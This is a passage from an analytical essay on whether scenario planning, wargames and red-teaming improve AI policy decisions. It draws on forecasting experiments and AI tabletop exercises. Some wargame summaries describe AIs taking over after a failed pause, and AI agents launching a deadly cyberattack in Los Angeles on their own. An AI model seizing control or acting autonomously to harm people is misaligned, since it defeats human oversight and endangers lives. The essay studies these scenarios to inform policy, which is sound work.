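After spending the morning on one scenario, the experts tended to change their opinions to fit it, although they had learnt nothing about which future was more likely. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgments. For investments that looked wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. Someone who reads a single vivid scenario, such as *AI 2027*, might adjust her plans to it in the same way.

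In the second workshop, experts changed 71% of all their judgments after the morning session, but only 37% of those they had been certain about. CNT would predict that people with conviction resist scenarios that conflict with their views. But some experts may have had good reasons for being certain, and a judgment already at the top of the scale could only move down.

In the third workshop, whose result matters most for AI, experts chose among four ways of investing in each kind of infrastructure, from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions.

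| Strategy | Before | After seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Building the capacity to pace is a flexible strategy of this kind, because it defers the choice of speed. If officials reacted to AI scenarios as these experts reacted to freight scenarios, more of them would probably favour building that capacity. But the study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also weren't accountable for their recommendations. And flexibility isn't always an improvement, since a port that needs a new railway gains little from keeping its options open.

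Scenarios may also help people abandon a failing plan. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios made players more likely to switch, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. *Overcoming strategic persistence* attributes this to scenarios fostering belief in a new strategy. That fits CNT well, because it suggests that people need another story to move to before they give up the one they have. It also resembles Dario Amodei's change in 2026, when he replaced only the part of his story about how fast to build. However, the players had no contracts, shareholders or careers that depended on the old strategy.

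*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) reports that staff at four companies moved towards more intuitive ways of deciding after taking part in scenario planning. People who think intuition is how we cope with radical uncertainty might welcome this change, but it might worry those who want officials to check their stories against evidence.

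### When a future seems likelier because someone described it

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years, found that scenarios could make them worse. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up, held around the time of Quebec's independence referendum. When Tetlock asked the plain question, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he divided the possibilities into detailed paths, with different election results, referendum results and economic conditions, the average total rose to 158%.

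The experts whom Tetlock called foxes were the worst affected. Foxes draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, whereas "hedgehogs" explain everything with one big idea. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their probabilities for Canada added up to 209%. When they adjusted these to total 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. A similar exercise on the Japanese economy led experts to raise their probabilities for things that never happened, and foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors (Econlib, 2006).

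An invented example shows why correcting the total doesn't repair the damage. An adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI by 2040 and an 80% chance that they don't. A workshop asks her about six different ways of losing control. Each sounds plausible by itself, so she gives each 10%. It describes only two ways of keeping control, and she gives each of those 40%. Her total is now 140%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a chance of losing control of:

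60 ÷ 140 = 43%

Her estimate has more than doubled because the workshop split the bad outcome into more scenarios than the good one. If it had described six good outcomes and two disasters, she might have left feeling safer.

A higher estimate is sometimes justified. If three of the six paths were real dangers that the adviser had never considered, her original 20% was too low. Tetlock could show that his experts went wrong because their totals exceeded 100% and because he knew what happened afterwards. Nobody can yet check the adviser's figure for 2040. She could guard against inflating it by writing down the simple estimate first and asking which new fact justifies any change.

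Scenarios don't always harm forecasts. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training before they forecast world events. Scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to imagine more possibilities and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

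They measured errors on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, on which someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are the scores in the first year for people who worked alone:

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups in the experiment, people with scenario training did better than those with none, and people with probability training did better still. The differences were small, but the training took only 45 minutes. Most of the questions closed within months, so answering them was more like forecasting the next AI model than forecasting AGI. Advocates of scenario planning would also say that it is meant to prepare people for several futures, and that predicting the right one is a separate skill.

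Pairs of best-case and worst-case scenarios have a poorer record. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand and plan production. Some also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The correct forecast was always 125 units. Students missed it by an average of 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with mild ones and 23.4 with strong ones. The larger errors led to worse production plans.

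The scenarios didn't make the students any less overconfident either. Of 408 estimates of how much demand could vary, all but six were too low. The researchers suspect that students focused on the scenario that matched the latest week, good or bad, and discounted the other, although the latest week in these graphs reflected only random variation. An official who has read one optimistic and one pessimistic account of the AI race might similarly give too much weight to the latest Chinese model.

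Seeing one extreme scenario can also lead people to exaggerate their forecasts for the opposite one. In two experiments, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* found that people made more optimistic forecasts for a best case if they had also seen a worst case, and more pessimistic forecasts for a worst case if they had also seen a best case. Strictly, what happens in one scenario has no bearing on what would happen in the other.

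### Testing a policy or arguing for one

Scenarios can also help sell a decision. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019) note in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* that project teams always show best and worst cases when they pitch to decision-makers. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers had more confidence in the team's expertise and were more likely to pick an ambitious project over a routine one. Readers of any set of AI scenarios can therefore usefully ask whether the policy its writers prefer could have failed in one of them.

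In their RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to build a range of futures, including some in which AGI arrives very soon, and to prepare for those that are plausible, serious and neglected. They endorse no forecast or scenario themselves, and they warn planners against settling on a comfortable future that seems probable. In their experience, plans for inconvenient futures are often useful in easier ones. They recommend a strategy that is flexible, adaptable and able to withstand shocks, which is close to what the freight experts came to prefer.

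The report mostly offers advice on how to test policies rather than arguing for a particular one. But it recommends that investment in innovation continue whatever people believe about when AGI will arrive. That could be right if the money goes into safety or medicine. It could be harmful if AI is hard to control and the investment speeds up its development, so this recommendation needs testing like any other policy.

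Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Planners who want truly different scenarios therefore have a reason to get some of them from other sources, even though developers don't control every sentence their models write.

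Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls on chips, made it harder for Chinese companies to copy American models by harvesting their answers, and helped democracies adopt AI faster. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules. In the second, Washington has left loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only months behind, China uses AI more effectively in its economy and armed forces, and its cheap systems spread around the world. Anthropic recommends three sets of policies to bring about the first future.

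The two futures differ in what Washington does, which is the thing it can choose. In both, the policies work if Washington adopts them. Adding one uncertainty that Washington can't control would give four futures:

| | China needs American chips and models to keep up | China can keep up without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington tightens controls** | America leads by 12 to 24 months | Not described |
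| **Washington doesn't** | China is close behind | Not described |

Anthropic does discuss the possibility in the right-hand column. It says there is little evidence that China's chip industry will catch up, and cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures are a good reason to think the possibility in the left-hand column is more likely. But an official can't learn from them what to do if the controls fail, or which early signs of failure to look for.

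Neither of the paper's two futures includes an American AI that its developers can't control. In the first, the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a data center" is used in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity without causing problems. Four months after the paper appeared, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because he feared losing control of AI.

Adding that danger would affect each of Anthropic's recommendations differently. Chip controls might look just as good or better, because a longer lead would give American companies more time to make their models safe. Faster adoption could look worse, because it would put unreliable systems into more hospitals and banks. An official shown only two futures, one good and one bad, has no reason to judge the policies separately and would probably accept or reject them together.

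Anthropic openly argues for a policy. It says the scenarios illustrate how today's decisions could shape 2028, and it admits that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line. Its view may be correct, but it competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and readers can't learn from its two scenarios how the policies might go wrong.

There is also little evidence on whether officials act on scenarios. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies of scenario planning and found a shortage of research on its influence. Even well-made scenarios can have no effect if they contain the wrong information, lack the support of key people, or are not part of the organisation's routines.

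No study has measured whether scenario planning changed an AI safety decision at a company or in a government, or whether any such change was for the better. A company could test for a change by recording what its executives intend to do about a new model, taking them through several scenarios, and asking them again, as in the freight planning study. It would also need a second group that discussed the model without the scenarios, to be sure that the scenarios made the difference. Telling whether a decision improved would be much harder, because its result also depends on rivals, regulators and luck. If a company delays a model and no disaster follows, it may never learn whether the delay prevented one.

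## Do wargames and red-teaming correct a mistaken story?

Planners can write several scenarios that all share one mistaken assumption. Red-teaming a narrative means assigning people to attack a guiding story's assumptions and state what would show the story to be false. AI companies more often use "red-teaming" to mean testing a model by trying to make it misbehave. A model could pass every such test even if the company built it because of a false belief, such as that a rival was months away from AGI.

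Organisations use several techniques to challenge a plan, and each targets a different weakness.

| Technique | What people do | Weakness it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One person argues against the plan, whatever she believes | Agreeing too early |
| Dialectical inquiry | Two teams argue for opposed plans | Assumptions that nobody has stated |
| Premortem | Everyone imagines that the plan has failed and explains why | Overconfidence |
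| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations | Seeking only evidence that fits a favourite explanation |
| Tabletop exercise | Players act as decision-makers in a fictional crisis | Forgetting that other people will respond |

### Real and appointed dissenters

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past experiments groups performed better with a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry than when they relied on experts without organised conflict. Schwenk pooled such experiments in *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) and again in 1990, and found stronger evidence for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*,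 gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to make a plan.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people agreed with her that the award should be low. In some versions, another person argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had prepared the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

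Participants who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held, while those who faced a sincere dissenter thought more widely. In a later experiment, Nemeth and her colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and the sincere dissenter again had the better effect.

Real disagreement can help a group find the right answer even when no member starts with it. In an experiment with 135 groups of three, each member had only part of the information needed to choose the best job candidate. Groups that began by agreeing on a weaker candidate hardly ever chose the best one, while groups that began divided did so more often, even if no member had favoured that person at first.

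An AI company may struggle to find sincere dissenters because some resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic. It could privately ask its remaining staff what they think of a plan, and invite someone who really disagrees to argue against it.

### Imagining failure

The best-known test of the premortem is a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins. Collins reports in *The premortem* that 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had already failed, reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

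CNT offers one explanation. If people tend to imagine one future at a time, those listing drawbacks may still imagine success, while a premortem has them imagine failure instead. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment doesn't establish that these students were.

Some evidence comes from real projects. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that premortems had greatly improved the project teams' ability to identify risks. However, the reviewers already considered premortems good practice, and identifying a risk doesn't prevent it.

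Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems in the US government, warn that news of a premortem may leak and weaken support for the strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to delay a plan or water it down. Miller and Rosenblum therefore ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. That may make people more candid, but without a record no one can check later whether their worries were justified.

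### Testing explanations against evidence

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer described a method called analysis of competing hypotheses in the agency's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts list several explanations and all the important evidence, then judge how well each piece fits each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Heuer chose this rule because the same fact often fits several explanations, so a long list of supporting facts may prove very little.

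American and British intelligence guides recommend analysis of competing hypotheses, but the method has done badly in tests. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or to work without it. Those who used it did not follow all the steps. Evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favourite explanation was mixed, and there were signs that it made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. They were also less likely to use information about how common each possibility was to begin with.

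Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami had already analysed the same experiment in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). The analysts who used the method gave less coherent and slightly less accurate probabilities than those who didn't. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent and then averaged several analysts' answers. These two papers count as one test because they describe the same analysts. But in a separate experiment in 2019, Martha Whitesmith also found that the method did not reduce bias.

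### Team B and the choice of challengers

In 1976 some of President Gerald Ford's outside intelligence advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. At their urging, the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outsiders see secret evidence and write rival estimates. The panel that became known as Team B assessed what Soviet leaders wanted. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, chaired the panel, and its other members broadly shared his outlook.

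Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. Team B also found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way of detecting submarines without listening for them, but suggested that they might have done so anyway, which left it unclear what evidence could count against the idea.

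The panel had a fair point that CIA analysts sometimes assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But in 1989 the CIA reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that it had exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. The CIA had needed a challenge from people who thought the threat was smaller than it estimated, but the panel's members thought it was larger. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

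Whoever picks the challengers can determine the result, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose nine experts put the chance that China's government is racing to AGI at 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%. A minister who consults the three most worried will get an average estimate of 80%, but if she consults the three least worried, she will get 20%.

This also limits the benefit of averaging. People's errors partly cancel out when some guess too high and others too low, but Team B's members were likely to err in the same direction. If Nvidia assembled a panel of honest experts to challenge the case for chip controls, or Anthropic assembled one to challenge the case for selling chips, the panel's conclusion would be easy to predict.

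### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Tabletop exercises let players discover how others might respond to their plans. The most thoroughly described one about AI is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had eight to 12 players, though some at conferences had up to 60. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides what to research, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

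Some results came up repeatedly:

- When companies made all their research public, they almost always ended up racing.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most powerful AI jointly. At least one party usually broke it.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- No team ever delayed deploying the most powerful AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

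Games tended to end better when governments cooperated, or when players paused before reaching AGI and checked that their systems were safe.

A game can't validate alarm about runaway competition, because its designers decide much of how its world works. In Intelligence Rising, they arranged for companies to race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments usually fell behind is partly a result of the rules. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) nevertheless reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about such competition. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper.

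The choice of players also affects the results. All five conference games took place at gatherings of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Players generally portrayed China's government as at least as careful about safety as America's. Since most of the games took place in Europe and the United States, this is better evidence of how Western players imagine Chinese leaders than of what those leaders are like.

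No team delayed deployment, which is striking, especially as many players came from backgrounds concerned with AI safety. But players know that nobody will die if the game goes badly, and a game in which everyone waits is dull. On the other hand, real executives face pressure to go ahead from investors, staff and their own financial interests.

An assumption that looks exaggerated can still prove useful. The game's designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, so that players would be less confident that they had plenty of time. By 2024, the designers thought the game's pace was surprisingly realistic.

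### RAND's crises and the AI 2027 games

RAND's exercises are shorter and more often involve people with government experience. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. In a typical exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising the president on a crisis, often as members of the National Security Council.

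*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence reports that China's leaders have started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

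This exercise shows how much people's advice depends on their beliefs about AGI, but it can't test whether the Chinese state is racing, because that is a premise of the scenario. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise built around Chinese AGI. Officials who play several such games may start to find a Chinese state programme more plausible, just as Tetlock's experts found futures more plausible after picturing them in detail.

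Another RAND scenario is a better test of a mistaken story. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran it four times with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, and described the results in a report also called *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for forceful measures, perhaps around Taiwan. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. Stopping those agents would require rapid cooperation with China, which a confrontation over Taiwan would have made very difficult.

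Participants looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted the government to trace attacks faster. Both are sensible ways to avoid relying entirely on the first plausible story. However, the designers chose the culprit and could as easily have made it China.

Participants in these exercises often list things they wish the government had. One such list, drawn from ten exercises with 119 participants, includes better disease surveillance and monitoring of how AI capabilities spread (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, also in *Infinite Potential*). Researchers could check a few years later whether agencies whose staff took part had built more of these things than other agencies had.

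*AI 2027* used wargames differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues held about 25 tabletop exercises while writing the scenario, and other people now run games based on the finished text. In Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, players act as governments, a leading company, the public or the AIs themselves, and each turn covers one to three months. The organisers recommend reading the scenario first. A game like this can't provide independent support for *AI 2027*, because the players have learned from the scenario what is supposed to happen.

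A player in two of the AI Futures Project's games described how different starting assumptions led to different outcomes. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and people kept control. In the other, China was the competent and worried country, but it had too little computing power and influence to win support for a pause, and the AIs took over.

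Organisers rarely find out what players later decide at work. The Intelligence Rising facilitators thought that some players had changed their beliefs a great deal, but they based this on watching and talking to players around the time of the game. The facilitators themselves became more afraid that a race would lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning if Western countries kept their autonomy. Their views may have changed because they learned something about the world or because they watched a game of their own design too many times.

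### Red-teaming the claim that China's state is racing

Suppose a minister's AI policy rests on the belief that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. A red team could start with three explanations that exclude one another:

- **State race:** the government is directing money and computers towards reaching AGI first.
- **Company race:** Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI without state direction.
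- **Wide use:** neither the government nor the leading companies put AGI ahead of spreading ordinary AI through the economy.

The team then compares the evidence with each explanation.

| Evidence | State race | Company race | Wide use | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China aims to be a world leader in AI by 2030 | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| The AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI | Slightly against | Fits | Fits | A little |
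| The state hasn't pooled companies' chips | Against | Fits | Fits | Yes, it counts against a state race |
| Zhipu wants its next model to be fully self-training | Fits | Fits | Against | Yes, it counts against wide use |
| Qiushi published a warning about an intelligence explosion | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |

The company race ranks highest because nothing in the table counts against it. But the table leaves out how likely each explanation was at the start, which Dhami and colleagues found analysts neglecting.

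Suppose the minister starts with a 40% chance of a state race and 30% for each of the others. She thinks that if the state were racing, there would be a 20% chance of seeing no pooled chips, because the programme might be new or well hidden. Under the other explanations, she puts that chance at 90%. She gives Zhipu's ambition a 60% chance under either kind of race and 15% under wide use. Multiplying these figures gives:

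- state race: 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.048
- company race: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162
- wide use: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.0405

Dividing each result by their total, 0.2505, gives 19% for a state race, 65% for a company race and 16% for wide use. A colleague could agree with every entry in the table and still disagree about China, because starting with an 80% chance of a state race, and 10% for each of the others, would leave them at 59% for a state race.

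They can still agree on what should change their minds. The most useful sign would be an order to Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to hand over chips to a single AGI project. Suppose the chance of seeing such an order within a year is 50% if the state is racing and 2% if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the minister's estimate of a state race from 19% to 86%, and her colleague's from 59% to 97%. If a year passed without it, their estimates would fall to 11% and 42%.

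This observation should affect whether the United States refuses a joint slowdown for fear that the Chinese state will reach AGI first. If Beijing pools the chips, American officials would need a way to inspect the resulting project before agreeing to slow down. If it doesn't, they would have less reason to refuse, and more reason to offer a slowdown if Beijing restrains its companies. The minister and her colleague should write down their figures before the year begins. Otherwise they could explain away the missing evidence, as Team B did with the submarine detectors.

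### A trial of red-teaming

Researchers could test whether red-teaming improves safety decisions by recruiting 180 teams of four from AI companies, governments and safety organisations. They would randomly assign half the teams to red-team a plan and the rest to discuss it normally for the same length of time.

Each team would decide what to do about two plans, adapted from real cases whose results the researchers know. One plan would rest on a sound story, and the other on a mistake that a careful reader could find. Teams would record their decisions and probability estimates before and after the discussion. Judges would then check whether each team had corrected the mistake, without knowing which method the team had used.

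A test of red-teaming needs to include sound plans, because a technique that makes people doubt everything would also make them drop flawed ones. Suppose teams that red-team abandon 60% of flawed plans and 50% of sound ones, while ordinary teams abandon 30% and 10%. Red-teaming catches twice as many flawed plans, but the gap between the two abandonment rates is only 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for ordinary teams. Whether red-teaming is worth using then depends on how much worse it is to launch a dangerous model than to delay a safe one.

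If ordinary teams abandon 30% of the flawed plans, the researchers need about 90 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. That means about 720 people, roughly the number of places RAND filled in its first 52 exercises.

The trial could also test the lesson of Team B. Two members of each red team would act as challengers. In half the red teams, a supporter of the plan would choose them. In the rest, the researchers would choose people who had privately opposed the plan beforehand. With 45 teams in each group, this comparison would detect only a large difference.

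A second stage would use real decisions. Several AI companies would let researchers randomly assign each product launch either a red-team exercise or an equally long discussion. Every launch would still go through the usual safety tests. Serious incidents are too rare to be the main measure. If 2% of launches led to one, the study would need about 2,300 launches in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall to 1%.

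Outside testers could instead examine each model a month after launch without knowing how the company made its decision. If they found a serious flaw in 40% of ordinary launches, about 80 launches in each group would be enough to detect a fall to 20%. The researchers would also count delayed or cancelled launches and, after a year, score the forecasts executives made at the time. Companies would have to keep the written records that Miller and Rosenblum avoided, so an independent body might need to hold the records in confidence until the last forecasts could be checked.
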